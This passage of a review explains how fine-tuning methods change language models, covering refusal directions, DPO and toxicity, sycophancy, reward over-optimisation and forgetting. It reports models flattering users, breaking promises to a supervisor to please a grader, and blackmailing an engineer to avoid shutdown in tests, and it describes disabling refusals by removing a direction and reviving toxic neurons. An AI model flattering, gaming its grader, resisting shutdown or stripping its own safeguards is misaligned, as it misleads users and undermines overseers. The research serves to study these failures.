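SFT made nearly all of the difference here, and DPO and reinforcement learning added almost nothing. The same was usually true of other texts, but a version of OLMo 3 became worse at judging short chat messages only when its developers applied DPO.

### The direction for refusal

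Du and colleagues found the direction for refusal in the same way, from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Adding this direction r to the model's vectors should make it refuse harmless requests. To stop it from refusing harmful ones, they removed the direction from every vector h:

h′ = h − (h·r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length one. If r̂ is (1, 0), the vector (3, 1) becomes (0, 1). The share of answers that began with a refusal was:

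| Requests | Change to the vectors | Base | SFT | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | None | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful | Own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful | Base model's direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless | None | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless | Own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless | Base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the chat model, and it was very different from the directions in both later models. The base model's direction may not represent refusal well, because that model rarely refuses. The average difference between its vectors for harmful and harmless requests could partly reflect the subject matter of the requests.

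Human feedback isn't needed for this change, since the SFT model also had a new refusal direction. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared OLMo models from successive training stages and found that a direction controlling refusal had appeared by the end of SFT and was largely kept in later stages. Removing it disabled refusals less effectively in the OLMo SFT model than in the models after DPO. In the table above, removal likewise had less effect on the SFT model, where refusals fell from 99 to 79 per cent, than on the chat model, where they fell from 98 to 1 per cent. Later training may therefore make refusals depend more on a single direction, although neither comparison isolates the effect of DPO.

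DPO can also bring out differences that tests after SFT miss. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of pretraining. After SFT, all six refused harmful requests about equally often, but applying the same DPO recipe to each made their refusal rates diverge.

Du and colleagues looked at entropy neurons, which make a model's probabilities more or less even without changing which token is most likely. They found largely the same ones in base and chat models, and could not explain why the two differ in confidence.

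### How DPO reduces toxic language

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO alone to GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer base model. They first trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to recognise toxic language from the model's vectors. They then found the 128 value vectors in the feed-forward layers that were closest in direction to the probe. Many of these raised the probability of swear words and insults.

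The DPO training data consisted of pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was the model's normal output, and the other was output that a program had steered towards toxic language. No person judged the pairs, so the experiment is evidence about the training method, not about human preferences.

On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights had hardly changed, and the toxic value vectors were still there. The input to their layers had changed and now activated the matching keys less.

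Suppose a toxic value has the key (1, 0) and the layer's input is (0.5, 2). The coefficient is 0.5, so the layer adds half of the toxic value to its output. If training of the earlier layers shifts the input by (−0.45, 0), the coefficient falls to 0.05 and the toxic value has almost no effect. This shift, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, comes from tiny changes to many values in earlier layers.

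Strangely, most of these values had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. GPT-2 uses a smooth version of the max function that lets small negative coefficients through, and most neurons have one on any given prompt. The update rule for a value, Δvᵢ = −ηmᵢδ, changes sign when the coefficient mᵢ is negative. But the value's contribution to the layer's output changes by

mᵢΔvᵢ = −ηmᵢ²δ

which lowers the loss whatever the sign of mᵢ.

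If the toxic values are only inactive, they should be easy to reactivate. Lee and colleagues multiplied the keys of just seven toxic values by ten. In the example, this would raise the coefficient from 0.05 back to 0.5. The model's toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model still predicted ordinary text as well as before.

### Later work on toxicity

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, agree that DPO leaves the value vectors almost unchanged, but they dispute that its effect comes mainly from silencing the toxic ones. They took four base models and set the coefficients of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, leaving everything else alone. If silencing these neurons were the main mechanism, this should have lowered toxicity nearly as much as DPO did. The actual share of DPO's effect was:

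| Model | Share of DPO's effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 23.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.5% |

DPO changed the coefficients of neurons throughout the feed-forward layers. Slightly more than half of the neurons contributed less to the toxic direction after DPO, and the rest contributed more. When Yang and colleagues applied the post-DPO coefficients to all the neurons whose contribution had decreased, toxicity fell below DPO's level in GPT-2 and Mistral and came close to it in the other two models.

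They also lowered toxicity without any training, by changing the coefficients of about 55 per cent of the neurons by 1 per cent each. They decreased the coefficients of neurons whose values point in the toxic direction and increased those of neurons whose values point away from it. For negative coefficients, they reversed these changes. Toxicity fell at least as much as with DPO in all four models, though the text matched the original Wikipedia sentences slightly less well.

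The two teams partly agree. Lee and colleagues had already found that the offset comes from small changes to many neurons, but they thought it reduced toxicity by keeping a few toxic neurons inactive. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the small changes directly cause most of the reduction. In both accounts, the model can still produce toxic text, but DPO makes it less likely to do so.

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, found signs in Gemma-3-1B that the way developers select answer pairs for DPO can affect a model's internal vectors even when its behaviour is similar. Ordinary DPO lowered the share of toxic answers from 23 to 11 per cent. New probes trained on the model's vectors after DPO could still detect toxic answers, but not very reliably, ranking a toxic and a non-toxic answer correctly 77 per cent of the time. When a probe had chosen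 the preferred answers for DPO, the share of toxic answers fell to 14 per cent, and new probes ranked such pairs correctly 93 per cent of the time. Each result comes from a single, noisy run.

Other feedback methods may change the model differently. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, further trained three small chat models with six methods, using LoRA on the attention layers. They tested how well a probe could tell preferred from rejected answers. KTO and GRPO made the answers easier to tell apart, while PPO and SimPO had little effect on this. DPO and ORPO made it harder in two of the three models.

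Part of this may be damage rather than a typical effect of the method, since ORPO also cut the Llama model's score on a general test of conversation from 6.33 to 2.12. All the models had already gone through post-training, so the results reflect an extra round, which may have a different effect from the first.

### Swapping weights to locate refusal

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the weights that make a model refuse harmful requests. They paired each of two safety-trained models with a matching model that had no safety training. In each pair, they copied either all the attention weights or all the feed-forward weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted how many harmful requests the resulting model refused. Each test used 30 requests that the safety-trained model refused and the model without safety training answered.

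| Safe model | Test | Attention weights copied | Feed-forward weights copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe-R1-7B | TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | SGXSTest | 2 | 17 |
| RealSafe-R1-7B | AdvBench | 10 | 27 |
| Safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | TwinPrompt | 5 | 21 |
| Safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | SGXSTest | 0 | 4 |
| Safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0 | 17 |

The feed-forward weights restored far more refusals than the attention weights in every test. In a larger test with RealSafe, they gave 61 refusals out of 100, compared with 8 for the attention weights. They also restored more mistaken refusals. Of 100 harmless requests that the safe model wrongly refused, the feed-forward hybrid refused 33 and the attention hybrid refused 2.

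Feed-forward layers hold several times as many weights as attention layers in these models, so copying them replaces much more of the model. The two kinds of weights also depend on each other. Together, the two hybrids in the larger test refused at most 69 of the 100 harmful requests, so at least 31 refusals needed more than either set alone.

Zong and colleagues also copied the feed-forward weights in blocks of four layers. In the larger test, copying layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals, but only 13 out of 100, and the next best block restored 11. They conclude that refusal is concentrated in layers 8 to 11, but copying the whole second half of the network, which doesn't include those layers, restored 44 refusals, while copying the first half restored 24. Copying more blocks didn't always restore more refusals. The best six of the seven blocks restored 64, while all seven restored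 61.

The evidence for the importance of feed-forward weights is therefore much stronger than the evidence for particular layers. But it comes from models with special safety fine-tuning, which may not have involved human preferences. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) cautions more generally that finding where researchers can read or control a behaviour doesn't explain how training changed the computation behind it.

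### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Many of these results fit the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model learns almost all of its knowledge in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it which format and style to use. Their main evidence, according to *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), was that fine-tuning on as few as 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to produce a good assistant.

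Other evidence comes from base models that behave like assistants without any further training. Laubrock cites 2023 work by Bill Yuchen Lin and colleagues, who got much of a chat model's behaviour from a base model with a suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. This makes sense for refusals, because after "I can't help with that", even a base model is likely to continue refusing.

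The similar locations of facts, the shared truth direction and the surviving toxic values also support the hypothesis. The unchanged effective rank of the weights doesn't, because Altaf's random updates also left the rank almost unchanged even though they ruined the model.

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from reasoning. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned models of several families and sizes on growing numbers of examples. The models had learned the style and format of a task after about 100 examples, but their scores on mathematics and multi-step questions kept rising with more. Performance P grew with the number of examples D roughly as

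P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to the results. If b were 5, for instance, ten times as many examples would raise the score by a factor of about 1.6. Zhou and colleagues had judged answers by how often raters preferred them, which may not reveal whether the reasoning is correct. The fine-tuned models could also learn to use facts from after the end of pretraining.

These experiments used SFT, but reinforcement learning can improve reasoning too. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, a small amount of SFT that taught OLMo-2-1B only the form of an answer was enough for reinforcement learning to then improve its reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether such gains are new abilities. *EvoLM* (2025) cites one study in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviour from pretraining and another that questions whether it produces any fundamentally new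 patterns of reasoning.

Laubrock's results contradict another sense of "superficial", that training changes only the last steps of the computation. Laubrock built hybrids from the early layers of one model and the later layers of another. The change in how the model judged who wrote a text came from weights in the early layers, and the better answers about negated statements came from the middle layers.

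*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) tries to make the hypothesis precise. It measures how much additional information a model needs, as a prompt, training examples or weight changes, to reach a given score on a task. A base model can reach a high score, but it often needs megabytes or even gigabytes to do so. After post-training, less than a kilobyte is enough, about the length of a short prompt. By this measure, an ability can come from pretraining even though most users could not use it without post-training.

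## How does feedback training change behaviour?

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version fine-tuned with human feedback, by having raters judge their answers to requests from OpenAI's customers. The raters preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions.

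The small model didn't know more than GPT-3 (it scored 55.9 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, against 79.1 for the large GPT-3), but it was much better at treating a prompt as a request. When someone asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, the largest InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 wrote three more story ideas, as if continuing a list of writing exercises. In tasks where the answer should use only facts from the prompt, InstructGPT models also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 per cent against 41). GPT-3 had no training in following instructions, so we can learn little from these numbers about how much human feedback adds to a model that has already been through SFT on good examples.

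### Losses on standard tests

Reinforcement learning with PPO lowered InstructGPT's scores on several standard tests. Ouyang and colleagues reduced the damage by mixing in next-word training on pretraining text. The scores for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt, were:

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
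| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

The mixture recovered all of the loss on two tests and most of it on the others. It worked less well when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and the mixture raised it only to 15.2. Raters liked the answers about as much as before, but training took twice as long.

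Ouyang and colleagues tried strengthening the KL penalty instead of mixing in pretraining text. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores didn't fully recover even when the penalty was 100 times its default value. One likely reason is that the penalty only compares the models' probabilities on answers to customers' requests, whereas pretraining text covers far more of what the model can do.

### Flattery

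Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear when it isn't true or deserved. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", they often abandoned correct answers, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. Llama 2's accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

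To see whether human preferences encourage models to agree with users, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers that raters had compared for Anthropic. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's views. A simple statistical model then predicted the raters' choices from these features. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best, and raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer an answer by more than about 6 percentage points.

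Reinforcement learning can amplify a small preference. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that answer a score log(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 points higher. In the formula for the best possible model, this difference multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.24/β). With β = 0.1, the factor is about 11, so a model that used to agree half of the time would agree 92 per cent of the time. Training that stops early would produce a smaller increase.

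Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against Claude 2's preference model, a reward model trained partly on human choices. Some forms of flattery increased and others decreased, probably because the preference model also rewards truthfulness and other qualities. When they used the preference model to select the best of several answers, it picked less truthful ones than it did with a prompt asking for the truth.

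Agreeing is often the right response, and the feature in Sharma and colleagues' study didn't separate deserved agreement from flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made this distinction in three collections of human preferences. A language model judged whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer agreed with it. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

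| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid raters) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often appropriate, which counts against the simple account that people teach models to flatter because they like flattery. But leaving out ties, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in about 59 per cent of pairs in the first two collections, and training can amplify a preference of that size. The researchers acknowledge that even a preference for deserved agreement might teach a model to agree in general. The figure for invalid claims in Chatbot Arena is also large. The results do suggest that flattery depends on who the raters are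 and what they judge.

Inappropriate agreement can also have causes that don't involve human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, using rewards from an AI judge. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often when the judge's criteria emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they suppressed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect; randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a profile of the user directly before the question had a larger effect, averaging 7 points across 14 models, without changing the weights.

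### Over-optimisation

Flattery can be a form of over-optimisation, the problem that the KL penalty is meant to limit. Early in training, improving the answers is the easiest way to raise the reward model's score. Later, the model increasingly produces answers that score well because of the reward model's errors.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Since people couldn't rate answers throughout so many training runs, a large "gold" reward model took their place. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgements and optimised language models against those. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

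R = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. For choosing the best of several answers, the curve was R = d (a − b d).

With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, quality under reinforcement learning peaks at d = 2.7, where the KL divergence is 7.4 and R is 1.36. At a KL divergence of about 55, the gain is gone, and beyond that the answers are worse than before training. Developers cannot detect this decline from the reward model's score, so they need fresh human judgements or another independent test to know when to stop.

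The curve measures agreement with another model, not with people. InstructGPT provides a rougher check with human raters. Ouyang and colleagues got the best ratings with a KL penalty coefficient of around 0.01 to 0.02, and poor ratings with either no penalty or a coefficient of 2. The poor ratings without a penalty are what over-optimisation would produce.

### Overconfidence and less varied answers

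Next-word training favours accurate probabilities. Suppose a model sees many similar questions where answer A is right 70 per cent of the time and answer B the rest of the time, and it can't tell which questions are which. The cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7. If each right answer instead earns a reward of 1, A earns 0.7 on average and B earns 0.3, so the model does best by always answering A. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the best probability for A is 0.99, so the model's probabilities no longer match how often it is right.

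Results in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 fit this calculation. The pretrained model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy, and the match became worse after post-training. The report compares the model only before and after post-training, so it doesn't separate the effect of human feedback from that of the other stages.

The same process makes answers less varied. Even if raters only slightly prefer one style of poem, the model gets the highest reward by writing in that style every time. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF produced clearly less varied answers than SFT, although RLHF models performed better on unfamiliar inputs.

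SFT can also sharpen a model's probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues measured how evenly models divided their probability between two versions of a sentence, usually one with a stereotype and one without. An even split gives an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty gives 0. The largest GPT-3 averaged 0.41 bits, the SFT model 0.24 and the PPO model 0.33. A PPO model trained with pretraining text mixed in averaged 0.41, but 0.24 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. Because the test has no right answers, it can show that a model is more certain but not that it is overconfident.

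A model's wording can move in the opposite direction and become more cautious. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed factors such as the cannonball's weight. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened partly because they had told raters to reward admissions of uncertainty, and the reward model learned to score them highly. Cautious wording is therefore a poor guide to how certain the model's probabilities are.

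### Forgetting with correctness rewards

Reinforcement learning seems to cause less forgetting than SFT when a program rewards correct answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of models with different settings, some with SFT and some with GRPO. The GRPO runs used only a reward for success, with no KL penalty. They then tested the models on earlier abilities such as coding, common sense and general knowledge.

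With GRPO, the models improved on the new task and kept nearly all of their earlier abilities. SFT produced equally good results on the new task but caused substantial forgetting, most of all in mathematics. The researchers compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, so a single bad setting can't explain the gap. The range of settings they tried still matters, because Joshi and colleagues found that SFT on tool use caused far less forgetting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches.

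Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence from the base model π₀ to the trained model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) log( π₀(y|x) / π(y|x) )

To test this with little computation, the researchers used a small network that recognises handwritten digits and items of clothing. They trained it further to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For a picture of an even digit, any even digit counted as correct, so there were many ways to solve the task. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 71 per cent in the language models. Measures of how far the small network's weights had moved explained only 34 to 58 per cent, which is further evidence that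 the effects of an update are hard to predict from its size.

A simplified case shows why learning from one's own answers can keep the KL divergence low. Suppose a picture shows an even digit, and the network considers only three answers:

| | "2" (correct) | "4" (correct) | "3" (wrong) | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Trained on its own correct answers | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
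| Trained on examples that always answer "4" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

Both trained networks are always correct, but the second had to give up an answer that was already right. (The last column measures the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), because the first version is infinite when a probability falls to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues' mathematical argument also uses this direction, and it predicted forgetting almost as well.)

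If the KL divergence determines how much a model forgets, SFT should cause as little forgetting as reinforcement learning when its examples are close enough to the model's own answers. In the digit task, the researchers could calculate the correct labels with the lowest possible KL divergence. SFT on these labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Nobody can calculate such a target for a language model, so this part of the evidence comes only from the toy task.

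### Negative examples or the model's own answers?

Song Lai and colleagues also found in 2025 that reinforcement learning forgets less. By Shenfeld and colleagues' account, they credit its use of negative examples, since GRPO lowers the probability of wrong answers and SFT doesn't. To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Method | Model's own answers? | Negative examples? | Forgetting resembled |
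|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | – |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Yes | No | GRPO |
| SimPO | No | Yes | SFT |
| Ordinary SFT | No | No | – |

The methods that trained on the model's own answers reached the same accuracy with a much smaller KL divergence, whether or not they used negative examples. This result favours the explanation based on the model's own answers, but it comes from one task and one small model. SimPO also has a different loss from GRPO, and its wrong answers came from another model, so it is an imperfect test of the effect of negative examples.

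In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) show a limit to the advantage of reinforcement learning. They tracked models through SFT and then reinforcement learning, again with rewards for correct answers. In one task, the models learned a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all count as 10, and were tested on a version in which they count as 11, 12 and 13. Accuracy under the new rule peaked early in SFT and then fell, while accuracy under the old rule kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered much of the loss but rarely exceeded the early peak.

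The same pattern appeared on six more general tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety. After training on mathematical reasoning, Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 55.3 at its best point during SFT, 51.1 at the end of SFT and 54.6 after reinforcement learning. In the card game, the recovery occurred only if SFT had left the model solving roughly 40 to 80 per cent of the problems, because the advantages depend on a mix of right and wrong answers.

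None of these experiments used human feedback, and InstructGPT's results look different. Its PPO model scored well below the SFT model on SQuAD, DROP and translation, even though it learned from its own answers and had a KL penalty. The comparison is imperfect because PPO started from a separate model that had a shorter round of SFT. But a reward for correctness stops changing a model once its answers are right, whereas a reward model can keep changing it by scoring some new style of answer slightly higher. Learning from its own answers may therefore protect a model's old abilities less when the reward comes from human preferences.

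### Learning to please the grader

A model may do what its developers want either because it has learned their aims or because it has learned what the grader rewards. If the grader rewards the right behaviour, both kinds of model give the same answers and receive the same rewards and the same coefficients in the update formula. Training therefore cannot favour one over the other until the grader makes a mistake.

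Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, devised a way to tell whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what its developer wants. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented news articles, memos and papers in which the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only these preferences, not how a model behaved. If the two copies then act differently, the difference shows whose preferences the model follows.

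The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The share of promises it broke was:

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
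|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. In separate tests on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the later versions also sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Their choices between the other three changed comparatively little. The trend towards the grader was clear on average but weak in some of the coding tests.

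*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) checks its method on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. On one style choice, this training raised the shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The method therefore detects reward-seeking where one would expect it, though not equally strongly in both models.

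The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways. The results also concern automatic graders, not human raters. Flattery by models suggests that human feedback can have a similar effect, with the rater's approval replacing the grader's, but a model can flatter out of habit without representing the rater at all, and nobody in this study tested that possibility.

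### How far does good behaviour carry over?

Human feedback on chats may not prepare a model for other kinds of work. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, most of the data for making it helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF chat data, which had no examples of the model using tools on its own. In fictional tests where it worked as an agent, Claude sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that the chat training mostly hadn't carried over to such situations, so the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AIs behave in stories.

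Researchers tried several remedies on Claude Sonnet 4, mainly with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Their tests gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
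| The same with nearly three times as much text | About 1% |

Examples of good behaviour helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Selecting the examples with the preference model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even worse, probably because that model was inaccurate at rating behaviour in such situations.

In the most efficient data, which looked quite different from the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test, and the resulting model also did better in a broader check for misbehaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19 per cent.

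If a model has been trained on dilemmas like those in a test, a good result on that test is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had such training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those dilemmas.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although few of the texts were related to blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. Reinforcement learning generalised better when the chats came with more varied instructions and descriptions of tools, even though the model never needed the tools. The researchers don't claim that any of this would stop a model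 from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.
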